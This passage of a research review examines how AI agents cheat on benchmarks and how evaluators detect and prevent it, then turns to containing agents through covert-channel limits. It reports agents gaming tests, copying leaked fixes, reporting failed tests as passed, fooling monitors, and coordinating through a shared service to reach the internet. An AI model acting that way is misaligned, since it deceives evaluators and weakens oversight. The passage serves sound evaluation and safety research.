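Thaman checked the automatic labels by reading 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs. Three of the flagged runs were false alarms, and none of the unflagged runs contained an exploit. But a sample that small leaves open that up to about 6% of unflagged runs contain exploits, which is higher than the average exploit rate. One author built the benchmark, and the newest models it tested date from 2025. Thaman reports that 72% of exploits by models with visible reasoning came with an explicit justification,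 but the paper's appendix describes its sample traces as reconstructions, so they are not evidence of what any model wrote.

### Reasoning training

DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero have the same architecture and initial training. DeepSeek then trained V3 mostly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero had a higher exploit rate than V3 overall (13.9% compared with 0.6%) and in each of the four families. This comparison is observational. All of the later training differed, so something other than reinforcement learning could explain part of the gap.

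OpenAI's models show a similar pattern, from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for the reasoning model o3. Anthropic's models fit the pattern less well. Thaman treats Claude 3.7 Sonnet as more of a reasoning model than the newer Sonnet 4.5, although both can reason before they answer. The drop from 3.9% for 3.7 Sonnet to zero for Sonnet 4.5 may instead mean that a developer can train the behavior away.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open models before and after reasoning training. It used eight settings, five of which involved no coding, to measure *specification gaming*, meaning actions that score well but that developers or users did not intend. In one setting, an agent has to summarise articles, but one of the files is empty. The scoring script is in the same folder and checks only the format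 of the answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the script and made up a summary of the missing article.

The rate of gaming rose after reasoning training in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%. Averaged over the models, it rose by 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because much of the training used coding problems. Some of the increase may also come from greater ability, since the earlier models sometimes didn't get far enough to game the task.

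The direction of the effect is better established than its size. DeepSeek's R1, a model related to R1-Zero, gamed these settings 56% more often than V3, whereas R1-Zero's rate in Thaman's benchmark was about 23 times that of V3. How much a model reasons on a given task seems to matter less than the training. All six models with adjustable effort gamed more at high effort than at low, but for three of them the difference was within the error bars. The two Claude models gamed at least as often with reasoning off as with it on.

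### Hardened environments

Thaman also ran the benchmark with four protective measures, first separately and then together:

| Protection | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Randomised intermediate outputs | 5.2% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% |
| Restricted file access | 4.1% |
| Protected grader and strict output checks | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

Agents completed 82.8% of tasks with all four measures and 83.2% without them, so the protections did little harm to honest work. If each measure independently stopped its own share of exploits, the rate with all four would be:

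6.5% × 0.80 × 0.68 × 0.63 × 0.58 ≈ 1.3%

The measured rate was even lower, which suggests that the measures complement one another. Thaman does not explain why the starting rate of 6.5% is higher than the 4.6% average of the main results, so the relative reduction of 88% is more useful than either rate alone.

Agents may still look for leaked answers in a hardened environment, even if the rate at which they find them is low. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, counted attempts in a sandbox where there was nothing to find. The 20 tasks were past bugs and changes from Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM, three large software projects. Gui removed all later project history, blocked the network and made the environment read-only, so that agents could study the code and propose a fix but not try it out. Nearly every model still searched for the existing fix, first in what remained of that history and then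 elsewhere on the system.

Models differed greatly in how often they did this. On the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, with three runs each, MiniMax M3.1 Flash searched at least once on nine tasks and Kimi K2.7 on one. That task was to repair a build system, and Gui considers it reasonable to inspect the installed packages for such a task. Gui did not count routine browsing of the history or remembering a fix from training. The counts may still include some honest work, because Gui did count some listing of installed libraries, which a programmer might do for good reasons.

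Gui argues that agents learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked answers. This is plausible, since Xiaomi found future fixes in its own training images, and agents keep searching even where there is nothing to find, which looks like a habit. But Gui had no access to the models' training. An agent could also work out the idea for itself. One DeepSeek agent appears to have done so when it reasoned that benchmark builders often copy a whole project and may leave the fix behind.

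Claude Opus 4.8 made essentially no attempts in Gui's tests, but Jain found it retrieving fixes in most of its successful runs. Jain's agents had web access and could edit and test code, while Gui's could only read it. The same model's behavior can evidently differ between harnesses, so Gui's conclusion that Anthropic has resolved the problem in its recent models is too optimistic.

### Instructions and permission to stop

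Some of the difference between studies comes from what the agents were told to do. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written specification. For example, a test might require a prime-checking function to report that 7 is not prime. An agent can pass only by violating the specification, so every pass counts as cheating. Agents don't need a leak to cheat in this way because they can read the tests.

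With a loose prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 92% of one set of tasks. When the prompt told it to stop and explain any flawed test, the rate fell to 1%. Similar wording lowered the rate only from 66% to 54% on the larger SWE-bench tasks. Letting GPT-5 end those tasks and ask for human help lowered the rate to 9%, but the same option made little difference for Claude Opus 4.1.

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, found an even stronger effect on 20 small coding tasks, each with one test that contradicted the specification. Under the original instructions, agents had to follow the specification, but their work would be accepted only if all tests passed. Five of the seven models cheated in 65% to 100% of runs. In 97% of the cheating runs, the agents recognised the conflict in their reasoning, and in 34% they described their own approach as a hack, hardcoding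 or cheating. When Ozer and Nti added guidance that the specification takes priority and that reporting the conflict is acceptable, no model cheated in any of 280 runs.

General instructions seem to work less well. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave agents machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, and judges classified 57.1% of final solutions as reward hacking, averaged over all conditions. Adding a rule about valid methods lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and DeepSeek V4 Pro hacked more often with the rule than without it. By contrast, *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026) found that telling three open models to construct original solutions sharply reduced their use of version history, published code and memorised fixes, with little loss of performance. It still recommends a strict sandbox, because an agent can ignore an instruction.

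### Failure and difficulty

Many of the incidents began with an agent that was making no progress. Opus 4.6 started to ask where its BrowseComp question came from after long, fruitless searches. AISI's most extreme case involved an unsolvable task, and unsolved tasks dominated the agents' message board at OpenAI. Failure may drive agents to look for shortcuts, but people investigated these runs because something had gone wrong, so we can't tell from them how most agents react to failure.

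Thaman's hard variants are a better test of the effect of difficulty. The median honest solution took 23 tool calls, compared with 12 on the standard tasks, and the exploit rate rose in all 13 models. If difficulty had no effect and each rate were equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all 13 rising would be 1 in 8,192. A single model's increase can still be too small to trust, as with Sonnet 4.5's rise from 0% to 1.8%. The hard variants also contained more decoy files, which Thaman groups with cached answers in the hardening policy as information an agent might exploit. Agents may therefore have had more opportunities to exploit, as well as harder tasks.

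Rates also rose sharply in chains of five steps, to an average of 8.1%, though that is only about five of the 65 chains. The fifth step is the first whose result an agent cannot check for itself, which may make a shortcut more attractive.

Gui, too, found fewer attempts on easy tasks. The only two tasks with no attempts were correcting a malformed email address and adding a file-type label. But Gui measured difficulty by how much a task's score varied between runs, so a task that every agent fails would also look easy.

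Ozer and Nti varied the pressure on the agents. Among the three models that cheated in their main experiment, repeated failure and criticism raised the cheating rate from 68% to 86%, while a threat of shutdown had no effect. This result was exploratory. The test they had registered in advance combined the two kinds of pressure, and the combined effect was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

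A model's internal activations may also reflect that a task is going badly. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) derived a "going badly" signal by comparing a model's activations on stories about tasks going well and tasks going badly, none of which mentioned cheating. In Qwen3.6-27B, the signal rose over the ten turns before the agent cheated, but 73% of the runs without cheating also reached the same level at some point, so a high signal does not reliably lead to cheating. Weakening the signal lowered cheating on one impossible task from 97% to 39%. Weakening it further stopped the cheating altogether, but the model then began to report failed tests as passed. In GPT-OSS-20B, the signal did not distinguish cheating from honest failure.

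In ImpossibleBench, agents cheated more on tasks that had been easier in their original, solvable form, which is the clearest evidence that cheating doesn't simply rise with difficulty. Zhong and colleagues suggest that on a hard task, even cheating requires understanding the code well. An agent on an easy task may also reach the contradiction sooner and have more time left to work around it. Letting agents resubmit after failing raised the average cheating rate only from 33% to 38%, and some of that increase could come from having more chances to succeed.

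Agents also take shortcuts without failing first. The o3 agent in Thaman's log task found the index before it had tried to parse the log, and Opus 4.8 looked up many fixes that it could apparently have written. Thaman's explanation is that agents take a shortcut when it is simpler than the honest solution. This fits more of the evidence than failure alone does, because repeated failure makes the honest solution look harder, while a leaked file makes the shortcut very simple. It is also consistent with *BAITBENCH*, where hacking fell as the datasets grew, probably because more data made an honest model easier to fit.

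### Whether stronger models do it more

The evidence on capability seems contradictory. Jain found more retrieval in newer Claude models, AISI found no clear trend, and Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more. These results can all be correct, because the studies count different parts of the same process:

rate of successful shortcuts = share of tasks with a usable shortcut × chance of trying it × chance that it works

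A more capable model is better at making a shortcut work, even if it is no more inclined to try one. Suppose two models each try to cheat in 20% of runs, and the weaker one succeeds in 25% of those attempts and the stronger one in 90%. AISI counts attempts and would give both models a rate of 20%, while ImpossibleBench counts only passes and would give the weaker model 5% and the stronger one 18%.

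The comparison also depends on what agents can access. Cursor's standard harness left the web and the version history open, which gave an advantage to models that search well. That skill would make little difference in a sealed environment.

A model's training can affect how often it cheats more than its capability does. In Thaman's results, Opus 4.5 and o3 completed almost the same share of tasks, but the exploit rate was zero for Opus 4.5 and 11.8% for o3. Zhong and colleagues found less cheating in Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 than in the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its runs and Gemini 3.6 Flash in all 120.

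The instructions an agent receives can hide a trend in these rates or create an apparent one. GPT-5's rate was 92% with one prompt and 1% with another, which would put it at opposite ends of a ranking.

A different definition can even reverse the trend. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, asked agents to build large programs, with visible tests for single features and hidden tests that combine them. They define reward hacking as the gap between the two pass rates:

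gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

Nearly all agents did well on the visible tests, but weaker models did worse on the hidden ones, so the gap between their two scores was larger. Some of the gap clearly came from gaming, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. But an agent can also honestly write features that fail to work together, and when the gap is used to measure hacking, these failures are included. The gap would therefore shrink as models improved, even if they were just as willing to cheat.

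The evidence does not show that stronger models generally cheat more or less than weaker ones. Capability seems to affect mainly what an agent can achieve once it tries to cheat, while training and instructions have more influence on whether it tries.

### Why the rates do not share a scale

It would be convenient to rank all these results from safest to worst, but their units and conditions differ too much:

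| Study | What counts | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thaman | An exploit in a step or chain | Honest solution available | 0% to 13.9%, by model |
| *BAITBENCH* | A judge's verdict on the final solution | Shortcut planted in the task | 57.1% of verdicts |
| Zhong and colleagues | Passing contradictory tests | Honest pass impossible | 54% for GPT-5 on one set |
| Ozer and Nti | Passing the contradictory test or editing the test file | Honest pass impossible | 0% to 100%, by model |
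| Zhao and colleagues | Gap between visible and hidden tests | Honest solution available | Percentage points, not a frequency |

The unit alone can change a rate several times over. If an agent has a 2% chance of using an exploit in each step, and the steps are independent, its chance of doing so at least once in a six-step task is:

1 − 0.98⁶ ≈ 11%

One study could report 2% and another 11% for exactly the same behavior.

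Researchers also choose tasks that are likely to reveal the behavior. *BAITBENCH* contains planted shortcuts, ImpossibleBench uses tasks that can't be passed honestly, and Gui picked tasks that agents solve only some of the time. These tasks don't represent ordinary work, so the rates are more useful for comparing models within one study, or one model before and after a change, than for predicting how often a user's agent will cheat.

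Most of the rates also include behavior that involves no leaked information, such as special-casing a test the agent was given. Two figures come closer to measuring leaks alone. Across 13 older models in a sandbox without internet access, leakage was the main exploit in about 1% of Thaman's observations. Jain's auditor found retrieved fixes in 63% of the successful runs of one newer model, which worked on public bugs with web access. Because the models and conditions differ so much, an average of the two figures would not describe any real agent.

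## Keeping test results valid

Evaluators have to decide which successes are invalid before they can remove them from a score. CAISI bases this decision on the evaluator's intent, as NIST's *Background* to its findings explains, while AISI treats actions as invalid only if they are out of scope or against the rules.

The two definitions can lead to different verdicts on the same run. In NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI acknowledges that its Cybench prompts did not tell agents to avoid published walkthroughs, so an agent that copied a flag from one broke no stated rule. The success is still invalid under CAISI's definition, but under AISI's that depends on whether someone judges the search to be out of scope. AISI's definition is better suited to judging an agent's conduct, and CAISI's to judging a score. NIST adds that loopholes make comparisons unfair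 because they penalise models that follow the intent of the instructions.

Some tests rightly allow internet access. AISI allows it in some hacking tests because a capable human attacker would have it. CAISI saw agents legitimately use software documentation and FactorDB, a public database of factored numbers that helps with cryptography puzzles. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline but lets agents in hacking tests install packages and visit approved sites.

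The same run can be valid evidence for one claim but not for another. Suppose an agent with web access repairs an old bug by finding the published fix and adapting it. This is fair evidence that the agent can resolve known bugs in popular software, which is useful to someone running an outdated version, but it is no evidence that the agent could repair a bug nobody has fixed yet. If the instructions prohibited looking up the fix, the run is also evidence about whether the agent follows instructions.

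Even for a single claim, some cases are borderline. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of leak for agents that search the web. At the lowest level, a search result reveals the name of the benchmark or a question's identifier. At the middle level, the agent finds the article the question was based on, and at the highest it finds the question together with its answer. The middle level is debatable, because finding the right article may be what a good researcher would do. The reviewer instructions in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) address a similar problem in coding tasks. They allow an agent to read reference code that the task requires, but count it as a leak if that code directly provides an answer the agent should have derived.

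### Inspecting a benchmark before use

Evaluators can look for flaws before they run a test. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a system in which a coding agent studies a benchmark's code, lists its flaws, and then tries to get the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks. It found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of them, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench.

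Most of these exploits involved gaming the grader rather than using leaked information. In six of the benchmarks, the main flaw was that the agent shared an environment with the grader or could influence output that the grader trusted. In two others, WebArena and MLE-Bench, a main flaw was that the agent could access the reference answers.

BenchJack's near-perfect scores show how much an agent could gain by cheating on these benchmarks. They are weak evidence of how often agents cheat, and they do not mean that published scores are false. BenchJack's exploits could use only what a tested agent could see and do, but it found them by studying the whole benchmark with the aim of breaking it.

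Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs stopped almost all of the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones, and the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the others. For example, if the agent and the grader run in the same process, a small repair cannot separate them. On the four better-designed benchmarks, three rounds of attack and repair brought the share below 10%. It reached zero on WebArena and OSWorld, although a stronger agent might still find exploits that BenchJack missed.

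A flaw in a benchmark also doesn't prove that an agent has exploited it. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, distinguished between the two when they examined nine set-ups from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of agents. They considered three routes by which answers could leak: the model's training data, retrieval during the run, and the harness itself. Of the 27 combinations of set-up and route, they rated 11 open, 13 partly open, 3 unknown and none closed.

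Yang and colleagues called a route closed only if they had complete evidence that it was blocked, so "none closed" does not mean that every route leaked. They confirmed leaks in four of the nine set-ups, one of them in an older version, and all four were through the harness. They confirmed no case of retrieval, although answers were easy to find. They ran 40 web searches for 20 SWE-bench tasks, and 7 led directly to information about the answer, 23 led to part of it, and 10 led to none. Reporting both the open routes and the confirmed leaks avoids making the leaderboard look either more compromised or safer than the evidence supports.

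Yang and colleagues also tested whether models remember SWE-bench Verified. They gave GPT-4.1 only a bug report and the project's name, and allowed it three guesses at a file that the real fix had changed. It named one for 71% of benchmark bugs and 61% of similar bugs from the same projects. The 95% interval for this 10-point difference runs from −3 to +23, so the difference could be due to chance. These figures exclude 98 of the original 199 pairs of bugs, because at least one report in each of those pairs gave away a file's name. A second test measured whether models could reproduce lines from the accepted fix, but the automatic scorer recognised only one of the five responses that human readers had judged to be reproductions, so they drew no conclusion from it.

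Simpler checks can produce many false alarms. Before release, *AppSci-Bench* (2026) searched everything its agents could see for words that might indicate a leak. The search got 348 hits on seven tasks, and a person who read them found no real leaks. Some hits came from the phrase "ground truth", which agents had used for test cases they invented. The search was deliberately oversensitive, and 348 passages are manageable to read. At the same rate of about 50 hits per task, a benchmark the size of SWE-bench Pro would produce about 36,000 hits.

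### Hidden tests

An evaluator can keep some tests hidden, as SpecBench does, to catch programs that pass only the visible ones. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test does all three in one query. SpecBench's 30 tasks range from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. Each comes with a reference program that passes both sets of tests, which shows that the hidden tests can be passed.

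Zhao and colleagues found that the gap between visible and hidden scores grew with the size of the program, though size predicts the gap only roughly. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Giving agents more attempts to improve their programs did not reliably close the gap.

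Hidden tests do much less to stop agents from retrieving existing fixes. If an agent copies the accepted fix for a bug, it passes the hidden tests as well as the project's own because the fix works. SWE-bench already hides its final tests from the agent, yet retrieved fixes passed in Cursor's audit, and only sealing the environment lowered the score. Hidden tests can also lose their value if an agent sees many scores on them, which is the problem the Ladder addresses.

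### Automatic detectors

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of detecting cheating on 154 hard programming problems: hidden tests, a check for changes to the test files, and a language model that judged the final program. Cheating was easy because agents could read and edit the visible tests. People reviewed anything that a detector flagged.

| Detector | Cheating or shortcuts missed | Honest work flagged |
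|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Three incomplete solutions by Claude that passed every test | Four solutions that were too slow or missed a special case |
| File check | Hard-coded answers, which require no edits to the tests | None, but it flagged Gemini for deleting a test script after solving the problem |
| GPT-5 as judge | 2 of 12 cases | 3 of 296 solutions |

The judge did best, missing 2 of 12 cases, both on a single problem with an incorrect test. But the sample is small, and the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 2% to 48%. The true rate could be higher still, because Gabor and colleagues only spot-checked the solutions that no detector had flagged. They expect judges to do worse on larger programs, and note that METR's detector had a 4.6% false-alarm rate on more complex tasks, compared with 1% for theirs.

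A low false-alarm rate can still produce many false alarms if cheating is rare. Suppose 1% of runs involve cheating, and a judge catches 83.3% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the honest runs:

share of flags that are correct = (0.01 × 0.833) / (0.01 × 0.833 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 46%

More than half of the flagged runs would be honest. With a false-alarm rate of 4.6%, only about 15% of the flags would be correct. So a person has to check the flags before anyone accuses a model of cheating or removes runs from a score.

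None of these detectors would reliably catch a leaked answer. The judge in EvilGenie received only the problem and the finished program. It could detect code that opens the answer file, but if an agent had read a good solution and copied it, only a record of the agent's actions could show that the program wasn't its own work.

### Reading transcripts

CAISI could not read all of its transcripts by hand, so it built the review tool described in NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). Three language models each receive the full transcript, the original score, the intended solution, and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what does and does not count. Each model rates its confidence from 1 to 10 and cites the relevant messages. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5, after people had confirmed the successful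 ones.

The reviewers were much more accurate with the context. Without the intended solution, they often mistook an ordinary way of finding a flag for cheating and had trouble telling whether the agent had succeeded. Averaging the scores makes the tool less dependent on one reviewer's mistake, but it can hide a correct minority view. If one reviewer is certain and gives a 10 while the other two each give a 1, the average is 4 and CAISI would not report the case.

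Three reviews of hacking tests found very different rates of cheating. CAISI found successful cheating in 0.3% of its Cybench runs. The "cheating agents" audit, which used the Meerkat tool, found that agents had used published solutions in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs, or 3.4%. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 tasks and concluded that 37.1% of the successes under the basic instructions involved cheating.

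Some of this difference comes from the denominators, since CAISI divided by all runs and the other two divided by successful ones. Under the basic instructions, about 210 of Kouremetis's 506 runs passed, and 78 of those involved cheating. That is about 15% of all runs, still some 50 times CAISI's figure. CAISI's sample included many older models, and Kouremetis also counted agents that read flag files from the evaluation infrastructure or looked for clues in the container's settings. The three figures therefore don't measure the same thing, but Kouremetis's result is a good reason not to apply CAISI's 0.3% to current models.

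In that study, the average pass rate fell from 41.5% to 26.1% after Kouremetis removed the successes that involved cheating. Stricter instructions, which listed prohibited actions and threatened automatic failure, lowered the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, four cheated more under a stricter prompt, and cheating shifted from web searches to probing the infrastructure. CAISI recommends stating the rules clearly and accurately and enforcing them, so that a model cannot raise its score by ignoring them.

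Transcript review can also show that a score is too low. In an earlier study of 6,390 transcripts from hacking tests, AISI found that one model had refused to engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts, so its pass rate was weak evidence of whether it could do those tasks.

Reviewers can only judge what is in the record, and answers a model remembers from training don't appear there. Reviewers may also miss a leaked answer that appears in one line of a long file the agent opened for another reason. The agent's own account is little help, because models in AISI's tests often wrote no reasoning about their cheating and did not reliably admit to it. When an agent does write out its reasoning, that reasoning can mislead a reviewer, as it misled Anthropic's monitor in the Mythos 5 run.

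It is also unclear how reliable the reviewing models are. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) lists as open questions how quickly the models' accuracy falls as transcripts get longer, how much their verdicts vary when they reread a transcript, and how many cases people need to check. These questions matter most for long tasks, where METR found cheating in especially informative runs.

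A falling rate of detected cheating could therefore mean that models cheat less or that they hide it better. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less on complex tasks. This may well reflect better training. But after testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR warned that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. An evaluator could test for missed cheating by planting known leaks and checking whether reviewers notice when an agent uses them.

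### A worked example

Sealing the environment avoids some of these problems because nobody has to recognise retrieval in a transcript. *Glasseek* (2026) reports both kinds of evidence for web-research agents. One agent, Agents-A1, encountered leaked material in 11.2% of its runs and answered 91.6% of those correctly. With the leaks blocked, its overall score fell from 63.4% to 58.3%. That is about half the 10-point drop expected if all of those correct answers had depended on the leaks.

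An evaluator might report a similar result as in this example, which uses invented numbers. An agent attempts each of 400 bug-fixing tasks twice, once with web access and once in a sealed environment. With web access, it passes 300. Reviewers flag 72 of these passing solutions as retrieved, and a person confirms all 72.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score with web access | 300 / 400 | 75.0% |
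| Share of successes retrieved | 72 / 300 | 24.0% |
| Score with retrieved answers counted as failures | 228 / 400 | 57.0% |
| Score with those runs discarded | 228 / 328 | 69.5% |
| Score in the sealed environment | 264 / 400 | 66.0% |

Of these figures, 66.0% is the best support for the claim that the agent can write its own fixes. Counting retrieved answers as failures underrates an agent that could have solved some of those tasks itself, as with METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. Discarding those tasks changes the mix, and may leave an easier set if agents mostly look up answers to hard tasks.

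With 400 tasks, the 95% margin of error on the sealed score is about 4.6 points:

1.96 × √(0.66 × 0.34 / 400) ≈ 0.046

The evaluator should also give a margin for the 9-point drop. Both scores cover the same tasks, so the tasks on which the result changed are the ones that matter. Suppose the agent passed 56 tasks only with web access and 20 only in the sealed environment. Then:

drop = (56 − 20) / 400 = 9.0 points

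margin = 1.96 × √(56 + 20 − (56 − 20)² / 400) / 400 ≈ 4.2 points

The drop is probably between about 5 and 13 points. The agent passed 20 tasks only without web access, which shows that results vary from run to run, so some of the 56 would also have changed without any leak. As in Cursor's rerun, the loss of useful documentation may also explain part of the drop.

The 24% figure should have its own margin of error, because reviewers miss cases. Suppose a person reads 50 of the 228 unflagged successes, chosen at random, and finds one more retrieved answer. The best estimate is then about five missed cases in all, which raises the share of retrieved successes to about 26%. But finding one case in 50 is also consistent with a miss rate as high as about 10.6%, or 24 cases, which would raise the share to 32%.

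The report could then read: "The agent solved 66% of tasks without access to published fixes (95% interval 61% to 71%). With web access it solved 75%, and it had retrieved the answer in at least 24% of those successes."

### What a test report should disclose

A reader can interpret such figures only with a description of what the agent could reach. CAISI discovered that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without, and it learned this from the others' published transcripts because the benchmark's documentation gave no clear preferred setting. A report should therefore state:

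- which version of the benchmark and its environment the evaluator used, which files and how much project history the agent could read, and whether earlier runs had left anything behind
- whether the network was blocked, limited to approved sites or open, and whether package installation was allowed
- the exact rules in the agent's instructions, and how many attempts and scores it got
- how many transcripts people and models reviewed, what counted as cheating, and how often the reviewers were wrong in a checked sample
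- whether the evaluator counted runs with cheating as failures, discarded them or reran them

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard should have an audit trail. The trail would include leakage checks, any hidden requirements that the tests assume, and, if a cleaner subset of tasks exists, a second score on that subset.

Publishing the transcripts lets others check the review. When programmers discovered the version-history leak in SWE-bench, they could use published runs to assess its effect on the leaderboard. But transcripts contain solutions, and *Glasseek* lists previous agents' solution traces among the sources where later agents found answers. NIST suggests publishing a representative subset and keeping the remaining tasks private. Solution files help reviewers but would also help a tested agent, so NIST suggests sharing them only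 on request.

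## Limiting what a contained agent can learn

A sandbox limits what an agent can do, but its contents may still reveal information about the system outside it. Even with every outgoing connection blocked, a sandbox can contain an employee's username, the address of an internal service, or traces of other agents' work. None of these alone lets an agent escape. But an agent that knows which services run alongside its sandbox also knows where to look for a weakness, so containment depends partly on limiting what the agent can learn.

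In May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, agents in OpenAI's training runs were leaving notes for one another in a shared package service. OpenAI found that they used the login it had given them for installing software, without exploiting any vulnerability. By May 26, information from these notes had helped some agents reach the internet.

### The confinement problem

The problem of stopping a program from leaking information long predates AI agents. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who wants to run someone else's program on confidential data without the data reaching the program's owner. If the program does its work badly, the customer can find evidence of that in the results, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

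Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds:

- *Storage channels* use something that the program can write and an outsider can read, such as a temporary file.
- *Legitimate channels* carry information that the program is supposed to send, such as the bill for its services. The amount on the bill could encode some of the customer's data.
- *Covert channels* are not intended to carry information at all. For example, a program's activity affects the speed of the whole computer, and other programs can observe this.

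The shared package service at OpenAI would be a storage channel in this scheme. Later writers use "covert" more broadly. The US Department of Defense's criteria for trusted computer systems (1985), for example, count a storage channel as covert if it lets a program transfer information in violation of the security policy.

The surest way to confine a program is total isolation, which means it never calls any other program. Lampson rejected this as impractical because even reading a file involves the operating system, which other programs share. Storage channels are fairly easy to block once they have all been identified. For legitimate channels, such as the bill, and covert channels, the customer can decide in advance what goes into the channel. With covert channels, the operating system must enforce that choice, perhaps by slowing the program down. Because enforcement can be inefficient,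 Lampson suggested limiting the covert channel's capacity as a less demanding alternative for customers who can accept some leakage.

Lipner reached a similar view in 1975. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, he concluded that closing storage and legitimate channels adds little overhead, but that closing the covert channel seems to carry an "unreasonable performance penalty".

An agent's test score can leak information, like the bill in Lampson's confinement problem. An evaluator who wants the agent to improve its work has to give some feedback, but can limit how much each score reveals, as Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm does.

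### Capacity in bits per hour

A channel's *capacity* is the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably. Millen (1987) took this measure from Claude Shannon's theory of communication and applied it to covert channels. Suppose that a shared system produces one yes-or-no signal every ten seconds, or 360 an hour. If the receiver never misreads a signal, the capacity is 360 bits per hour. If random variation makes the receiver misread 40% of them, each signal carries far less:

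1 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.4 + 0.6 × log₂ 0.6 ≈ 0.02905 bits

capacity = 360 × 0.02905 ≈ 10.5 bits per hour

That is very slow, but identifying one of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions takes only about 10.3 bits. In principle, the channel could carry that much in about an hour, though a real sender would need longer because short messages cannot use a channel's full capacity. Lampson had observed that any nonzero effect on the system, however small, can carry information reliably.

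Capacity is an upper limit that assumes a sender encodes the message as well as possible. An accidental leak has no sender, so it usually carries less.

The Department of Defense set rough limits for systems that handle classified information. This table converts them to hourly rates and gives the time each would take to carry two secrets. The smaller is the 37 bits that identify three lines in a log of 10,000, and the larger is a 1 MB file:

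| Rate | Department's view | Bits per hour | 37 bits | 1 MB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | High above this | 360,000 | 0.4 seconds | 22 hours |
| 1 bit per second | Acceptable below this in most settings | 3,600 | 37 seconds | 93 days |
| 0.1 bits per second | Use should be auditable above this | 360 | 6 minutes | 2.5 years |

A rate limit can protect a large file quite well, but it does little to protect a short secret such as a password or a test answer. It also doesn't prevent a leak that happens all at once, such as when an agent opens a grader's index file.

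The department chose 100 bits per second because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. In *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993), the National Computer Security Center acknowledged that no specific policy justified the two lower limits, and that the right limit depends on how people use the system. A current US government control, reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-31*, lets each organisation set its own limit and adds that the organisation should measure some of its channels in actual operation.

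The center described three ways to deal with a known channel: remove the sharing that creates it, reduce its capacity, or record its use. All three have drawbacks. Giving each program a fixed share of memory removes one kind of channel but leaves some memory idle. Making the computer's clock less exact slowed one system by 5% to 6%. Running extra programs to add noise reduced the capacity of typical channels by up to 75%, but also slowed the system. A 75% reduction only makes a leak take four times as long, so the 37 bits that took 37 seconds would take about two and a half minutes.

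### How much a strong reasoner could learn

These limits are less reassuring if an agent can learn something important from very little information. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued in a short story that it might be able to.

In *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008), humanity stands for an AI that thinks much faster than the people containing it. Stars begin to flicker in a pattern that sends Earth one bit per second, and after a month and a half people have received about 4.2 million bits, or half a megabyte. The people in the story are cleverer than we are and study this message for ten years before the next one arrives. They work out that it is a picture of a five-dimensional world, and they infer much of its physics from later pictures. Eventually they understand the senders' psychology, persuade them to provide internet access, and escape their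 control without raising suspicion.

Yudkowsky accepts that a given amount of data limits what anyone can learn from it, because one more bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities. But the limit is very high, since twenty bits are enough to single out one of about a million equally likely explanations. He claimed that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading theory.

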